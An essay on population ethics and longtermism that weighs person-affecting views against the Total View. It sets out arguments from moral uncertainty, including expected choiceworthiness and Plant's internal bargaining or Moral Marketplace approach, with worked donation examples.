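On the smallest estimate of the future population, only AI safety work is more cost-effective than bed nets, by a factor of 4,000. It also has the least evidence behind it of the interventions compared. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on its cost-effectiveness, and they rely on expert surveys and their own judgement.

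Their answer on population ethics relies just as much on AI. They grant that on a person-affecting view, extinction is in itself "at worst neutral", so the case for preventing it may depend on controversial theories. But an enormous population, perhaps mostly of conscious AIs, could still exist after an AI takeover or under a dictatorship enforced by AI. Work on AI could then change how good those lives are rather than how many there are.

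Greaves had made the same point in an interview with Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*. She said she and MacAskill hoped to surprise people who think longtermism matters only to total utilitarians.

This answers Plant's point about non-identity on a *wide* person-affecting view, which allows us to compare Angela's life with Bob's and prefer the happier one, though creating either is no better than creating nobody. On a *narrow* view such as Plant's, we cannot compare two outcomes in this way if they contain different people. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill concede that narrow views conflict with their argument, and call these views implausible "for precisely this reason". They give little argument for rejecting them.

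Someone with a wide view can't adopt the table's figures unchanged either. The AI row covers both catastrophes that would leave nobody alive and those that would leave many people living badly, and only the second kind threatens the far future on such a view. A commenter on an earlier version of the paper noted that its estimate for influencing a future world government was only about 30 times the figure for the Against Malaria Foundation. Less optimistic assumptions could easily erase that advantage.

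Greaves also disagrees with Plant at an earlier step in the argument. In the interview, she said she was "pretty sympathetic" to the idea that existing can be better for someone than never having been born. If that idea is right, Bob benefits from existing, and even someone who cares only about what is good for people has a reason to create happy lives.

### Amy and Bobby

Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, a March 2024 working paper that PhilArchive lists as a manuscript, argues against narrow views, which Greaves and MacAskill's footnote does not do. Thornley notes that a growing number of philosophers accept what narrow views imply about the ordinary non-identity problem, which gives Plant some support for thinking these views deserve another look.

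To make trouble for them, Thornley adds a third option to the usual choice:

1. Create Amy, with a wellbeing of 1.
2. Create Bobby, with a wellbeing of 100.
3. Create both, each with a wellbeing of 10.

If only the first two options are available, a narrow view permits either. If the third is also available, it seems wrong to create Amy alone, because she could have had 10 instead of 1 and Bobby could have had a good life too. It also seems wrong to create both, because Bobby would have been far happier if created alone. That leaves creating Bobby alone. But then adding an option that we should not choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before. Thornley finds all three responses implausible.

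On Plant's strict version, only people who exist under every option count, so neither Amy nor Bobby does. All three choices are therefore permissible, including giving Amy a life at 1 when she could have had one at 10. Someone who has already accepted the conclusion about the landmines may not find this much worse.

One commenter objected, much as Plant might, that Amy and Bobby are hypothetical and that Thornley was treating them as if they already had identities. Thornley restated the choice as whether to combine one pair of egg and sperm, another pair, or both, and the problem remained.

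Thornley also argues against wide views, using a case where the choices come years apart. If you have Amy when you could have waited and had the happier Bobby, a wide view may require you to have Bobby too, decades later. Yet you would have been free not to have him if you had never had Amy. This objection bears on Malde's list of surviving priorities, which depends on something like a wide view. But longtermism is little affected if Thornley is right, since the likely alternative is a theory on which happy future lives count and extinction is a disaster.

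Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term*, which is also not aimed at Plant, contains impossibility results against anyone who would reject longtermism on moral grounds even if we had promising ways to help vast numbers of future people. Wilkinson thinks sceptics would do better to dispute the facts, as Plant does when he doubts that we can steer the distant future at all.

### The 2025 forum debate

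Plant seems to have published little on longtermism or AI since his exchange with Malde. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, lists a forthcoming piece by him among the key objections to longtermism, but that piece may well be the review itself.

The same issues came up in March 2025, when the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to prevent extinction or improve the future. One invited participant, apparently the researcher Michael St Jules, said that person-affecting intuitions were his biggest reason for doubting the value of preventing extinction. Someone asked him whether anything we do for future people can benefit them, given that it changes which people will exist. He conceded that it probably can't, in the strict sense, and appealed instead to wide views and to asymmetric ones, on which preventing miserable lives is good.

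Another participant answered with an argument credited to the philosopher Teru Thomas. It compares four outcomes, with a dash where someone never exists.

| Wellbeing of | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second person | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Third person | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth person | – | 2 | – | – |

B and C have the same number of people at the same levels of wellbeing, so they seem equally good. C and D have the same people and the same total wellbeing, so a utilitarian should consider them equally good too. (The participant said that D's total is higher, but both totals are 9, and the argument still works.) B is therefore as good as D.

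But D is A with one more happy person, so if adding happy people is neutral, D is no better than A. B is therefore no better than A, even though B has two happy people instead of one person whose life is not worth living.

The person who appears to be St Jules found this argument "pretty compelling", but took it as evidence that there may be no single ranking of outcomes from worse to better. The argument is awkward for asymmetric views, but it creates no new difficulty for Plant, because his two premises from 2018 already imply that preventing a miserable life does not make the outcome better.

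One participant in the debate, apparently MacAskill, made a point that bears on Plant's doubts about a moral revolution. US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, which implies that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Others doubted that the agencies' figure could be applied to such an extreme case.

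But if present people have this much reason to prevent extinction, governments may eventually pay for it even without longtermism. The same participant concluded that longtermists can add more by working on what others will neglect, such as how we use resources beyond the solar system. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* has a similarly broad list of priorities, including AI character, the welfare of digital minds and preventing AI-assisted coups.

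Some of these would be priorities even without longtermism, but how distant stars are used matters little to most people now alive. So longtermism might change our priorities after all. However, almost everyone who would benefit is someone whose existence depends on what we do, and Plant denies that we can make such people's lives go better.

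## The reply from moral uncertainty

Plant has never claimed to be certain about population ethics, which leaves some chance that the Total View is right. Many longtermists argue that even a small chance is enough reason for someone who mostly believes a person-affecting view to work against extinction, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. They reason that extinction would be an enormous loss if the Total View is true, whereas if it is false, someone who puts extinction first has only spent money that could have done more for people alive today.

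The usual formal version of this argument is maximising expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defended in a 2020 book. For each option, you multiply each moral theory's valuation by your credence in that theory, meaning how likely you think it is to be true, and add up the results. You then choose the option with the highest total. People handle uncertainty about the weather in roughly the same way when they decide whether to carry an umbrella.

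### How a small credence can decide

In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) worked out what this method implies for someone who divides their credence between the Total View and its main rivals, including presentism and necessitarianism. They found that, for any nonzero credence in the Total View, the method favours the option that is best on that view if enough future people are at stake.

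The reason is that the loss from extinction on the Total View grows without limit as the possible future gets larger, while any benefit of running the risk on the rival views never exceeds a fixed amount. That benefit might be, for example, that people alive today end up a little better off. If the possible future is large enough, the loss outweighs the benefit even after you multiply it by a tiny credence in the Total View.

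Greaves and Ord give an example in which humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century. People alive today could give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The sacrifice is equivalent to seven million lives, and the expected gain on the Total View is 700 million lives. The Total View therefore favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it, and a credence of about 1% in the Total View is enough to justify it. In a similar example about settling 100,000 other planets, a credence of one in 100 million is enough.

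On some theories similar to the Total View, a new life makes the world better only if it is happier than some critical level. Someone who gives these theories a lot of credence, and expects future lives to be mediocre, could instead favour a smaller population.

The calculation also needs a common unit of value. Greaves and Ord assume that making an existing person happier is worth the same on both views, so the views differ only on whether future people count. This assumption is natural for these two views, but we could instead rescale them to have equal influence, for instance by making the gap between the best and worst options the same size on each. Greaves and Ord report that the Total View dominates only on some versions of this approach, and in more complicated circumstances.

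Greaves and Ord also leave out theories on which some outcomes cannot be compared, and Plant's may be one of them, given his 2018 conclusion about creating new lives. Their result covers a necessitarian who gives contingent people zero weight, but it does not strictly cover Plant's conclusion. Plant could therefore reply that the result does not apply to his view, though he would still need to explain how to weigh a theory that offers no comparison against one that does.

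A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum used the result to argue that defenders of person-affecting views would have to find a flaw in Greaves and Ord's reasoning, show that we can have virtually no credence in the Total View, or argue that expected value is the wrong way to handle moral uncertainty. The commenter thought the last option was probably the most promising.

Another participant objected that the method would also favour some theories over the Total View. On some theories, a sufficiently terrible harm outweighs any number of lesser ones. If we set the units so that such a theory agrees with the Total View about ordinary harms, it will dominate the Total View just as the Total View dominates person-affecting views. This is a serious problem for longtermists who rely on the argument, because they need a reason to accept the method's result against Plant while rejecting its result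 against their own view.

### A gift of $10,000

An example with illustrative figures shows how much depends on the method. Suppose a donor can use $10,000 either to save two lives now or to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a hundred billion. (This is the rate in Lewis's cost model, where $1 billion buys a reduction of one in a million.) In expectation, the reduction prevents 0.08 deaths among the eight billion people alive today and, if 10^16 people could live in the future, secures 100,000 of those lives. The donor has 99% credence in a person-affecting view and 1% in the Total View.

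| Use of $10,000 | Lives, on the person-affecting view | Lives, on the Total View | Total weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving lives now | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reducing extinction risk | 0.08 | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |

Reducing extinction risk comes out about 500 times better than the alternative. It would still come out ahead if the donor gave the Total View only a one in 50,000 chance of being true.

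Now suppose the donor divides the money in proportion to their credence in each view. Work against extinction gets $100, which secures 1,000 future lives in expectation, and the other $9,900 saves 1.98 lives now. Because the split depends only on credence, it would stay the same even if the future were a trillion times larger.

### Plant's alternative

Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) proposes internal bargaining as a better way to decide. You imagine dividing yourself into agents, each completely committed to one moral theory. You give each agent a share of your money and time equal to your credence in its theory. The agents can spend their shares as they please or make deals with each other, and you should do whatever they would end up doing.

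If the agents agree on the best charity, all the money goes there. If their aims conflict, they have a reason to trade. Suppose one agent wants to save lives and another thinks the Earth is overpopulated and wants fewer births. If they spent separately, their donations would largely cancel out. If both think relieving poverty is nearly as good as their own favourite cause, they would do better to fund that together.

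Some choices are harder to divide. Plant imagines a diner with 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% credence that it is fine. Eating 40% of a salad and 60% of a steak would satisfy neither agent. But the agent who sees nothing wrong with meat doesn't mind much what the diner eats, so it can agree to the salad in return for a later favour, such as more charity work. It could also insist on meat because it has the larger share of the credence. Plant expects such insistence to be rare, since the other agent could then refuse to cooperate when it mattered more.

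In the case closest to the dispute about longtermism, someone has 60% credence in the Total View, which favours reducing existential risk, and 40% in a person-affecting view, which favours relieving poverty. Plant supposes that neither agent has anything to offer the other, so 60% of the money goes to existential risk and 40% to poverty. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would send all of it to existential risk, unless diminishing returns there made poverty relief a better use of the last few dollars.

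Plant thinks many people would want to split the money here, and that they need to justify doing so. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, has defended a similar practice called worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind each worldview one finds plausible.

Plant's other main argument concerns fanaticism, the tendency to let a very unlikely theory dictate decisions because so much would be at stake if it were true. His example is a donor who is about to save a child from malaria, then learns of a charity that reliably converts people to a religion the donor hardly believes in. In that religion, each conversion saves a soul from eternal damnation. Maximising expected choiceworthiness seems to require funding the conversions. Under internal bargaining, the religion's agent controls almost no money, so it has little effect.

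This is less damaging to longtermism than Plant suggests. Greaves and Ord also reject letting a minuscule credence in a theory determine what we do, and give the example of a theory on which it is extremely good to set cats on fire. But they think the Total View deserves a credence of at least about 1%, because every theory of population ethics has serious problems and a sizeable minority of specialists accept this one. One can ignore the conversion charity and still take a 1% chance seriously. However, they admit that it is not unreasonable to see their result as a reason to reject the method, and they don't argue against doing so.

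Under Plant's scheme, sceptics cannot ignore longtermism either. If no trades are made, someone with a 10% credence in theories that support it should give it 10% of their resources. Plant remarks that longtermists "may consider this a victory of sorts". The Total View's agent could also spend its whole share on a tiny chance of preventing extinction. Plant finds it especially troubling to sacrifice a certain benefit for one that is probably worthless, but he is not troubled in the same way by a small chance of achieving something we know to be valuable.

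He admits that his scheme has trouble explaining why we should study ethics. If you expect further study to move you towards the Total View, the person-affecting agent stands to lose money and will oppose the study. One commenter replied that each agent is certain of its own theory, and so should expect study to confirm it. This seems a fair reading of the metaphor, but it means that the agents support study only because they ignore what you expect to learn.

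### The earlier model and its problems

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, had already developed a more mathematical version, based on John Nash's theory of bargaining. With two theories, you choose the option that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)ᵖ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)¹⁻ᵖ

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values of the option on each theory, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the values of what happens if the agents fail to agree, and *p* is your credence in the first theory. Because the formula multiplies the gains instead of adding them, making everything a thousand times more valuable on one theory leaves the choice unchanged. So the theories do not need a common unit, and the Total View cannot win just because its numbers are larger.

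Greaves and Cotton-Barratt nevertheless had doubts. The formula requires us to specify what happens if bargaining fails, but the bargaining is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen. They suggest it could be a lottery weighted by credence, the worst available outcome for each theory, or doing nothing. The choice matters because some answers leave a high-credence theory in such a weak bargaining position that an unlikely theory can still determine the decision.

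They also doubted that the model captures why people want to split their donations. In a simple case, it rates dividing the money 60–40 and tossing a weighted coin to decide who gets all of it as equally good. Few people who want to split the money would be equally happy with the coin.

Their other objection is that the model's answer depends on how many decisions we consider together. Jenny is equally confident in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one, and much more strongly favours giving the money to reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favours giving it to the homeless but strongly opposes killing. If Jenny takes the decisions separately, the model's answer is to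 toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, each agent gives way on the issue that matters less to it, so she lets the two die and gives the whole million to reducing extinction risk.

In 2019, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. By the time their paper appeared in a journal, as *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they considered it an open question which was better. Both times, they mainly compared bargaining with a version of maximisation that rescales theories to make their influence more equal. Even if that version is better than bargaining, it does not follow that a 1% credence in the Total View should determine where all the money goes.

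A forum commenter who had read both papers worried most that Plant's version assumes each theory should control a share of the money equal to one's credence in it. The commenter thought that if this split is right, a theory of moral uncertainty should derive it. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, credences act as bargaining power, and the resulting split need not be proportional to them.

Plant answered that someone who is 80% confident in a theory would naturally think of giving it 80% of their money and time, whereas giving it 80% of the "bargaining power" is not intuitive. He accepted that the best version was still an open question. His answer explains why proportional shares are appealing but does not derive them, and the $100 in the example above depends entirely on them.

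Wei Dai, another commenter, raised a puzzle about trades between the agents. Suppose the Total View's agent gives up its $100 in exchange for control of all the money if the future turns out to be vast. The person-affecting agent accepts because it thinks a vast future very unlikely. Then new evidence shows that the future will be vast. If the donor must honour the deal, a theory with 1% credence now controls all the money, which is the result Plant wanted to avoid. One commenter suggested honouring only the deals that the agents would have made had they known what the donor knows now. This would rule out the trade, because the person-affecting agent would have refused it.

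### The moral marketplace

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) turned Plant's sketch into a formal theory in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, published in the philosophy journal *Ergo*. They call it Moral Marketplace Theory because it treats the agents as traders who own their shares. If the agents fail to agree, each spends its share as it thinks best, so they depart from the proportional split only when a deal would benefit them both.

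To choose between possible deals, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a version of Nash's formula without the exponents, so credences affect the result only through the size of the shares. Their example is Jane, who is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is gravely wrong to create people. She can divide her savings between a fertility charity, a contraception charity and bed nets. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions she gives to each, the values on the two theories are

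- total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*
- anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

If each agent spends half the savings on its favourite charity, both values are 0. If they put everything into bed nets, both values are 3, and no other division gives a higher product. Jane should therefore give all her money to bed nets, although neither theory ranks them first.

The proportional shares still rest on intuition and an analogy with property rights, so the forum objection remains. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also stipulate that credences enter their formula as exponents, which may be no less of an assumption.

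For choices that cannot be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a lottery in which each agent's chance of winning equals the credence in its theory. The agents can make deals before the draw. If you have 10% credence that you should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and no deal is possible, the lottery gives a 10% chance that you push him. One of the three authors finds that plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The alternative they offer is to choose whichever option is most likely to win, which here means not pushing him.

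They also reply to the objection about Jenny, arguing that your options are the plans you can decide on now. Nobody can settle every choice for the rest of their life, but Jenny can easily consider two choices together. She should therefore let the two people die and give the $1 million to reducing extinction risk, which Kaczmarek and colleagues consider the right result. So in a case where Plant and his co-authors endorse the result, a theory with 50% credence determines where all the money goes.

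### Good but not the best

Lewis ended his 2018 post on present lives with a point about moral uncertainty. He imagined a "moral parliament" in which each theory has a party. He thought that, however large the person-affecting party was, reducing existential risk would look more valuable if person-affecting views rated it good but not best than if they rated it worthless. Plant's scheme also lets theories compromise, but there the point holds only if the agents can find a deal.

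In the example of the $10,000 gift, the person-affecting agent controls $9,900 and spends it all on saving lives now, which helps present people 25 times as much as reducing extinction risk. It would do the same if the ratio were only two to one, so reducing extinction risk gets no extra money for being second best. If these are the only two uses for the money, there is also no deal to make, because every dollar moved to reducing extinction risk makes the outcome worse on the person-affecting view.

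A third option can change this. Suppose $10,000 spent on pandemic preparedness would save 1.8 present lives and secure 20,000 future ones. The Total View's agent can offer to stop funding its preferred extinction-risk work if the other agent moves some money into pandemic preparedness. Under the formula that Kaczmarek and colleagues use, about $730 goes to it and the rest to saving lives now. The gift then secures 1,460 future lives instead of 1,000 and saves very slightly more present lives. Both agents gain, and existential-risk work receives seven times as much money as without trade.

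This deal is possible because the pandemic work is nearly as good for present people as the best alternative. If the pandemic work saved only 0.8 present lives, ten times as many as the extinction work in the example, it would need to secure more than 62,500 future lives for any deal to benefit both agents. Perhaps few projects do that well for both present and future people.

The agents can also trade across different decisions, as Jenny's do. Plant imagines a student choosing a career and where to donate. The student might work in international development but give much more to AI safety than a simple split would suggest. Lewis's point holds here. The more good AI safety does for people alive today, the less the person-affecting agent loses when donations go there, and the less it needs in return.

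An agent with Plant's combination of views would be harder to bargain with and would want a lot in return for each dollar diverted from treating depression.
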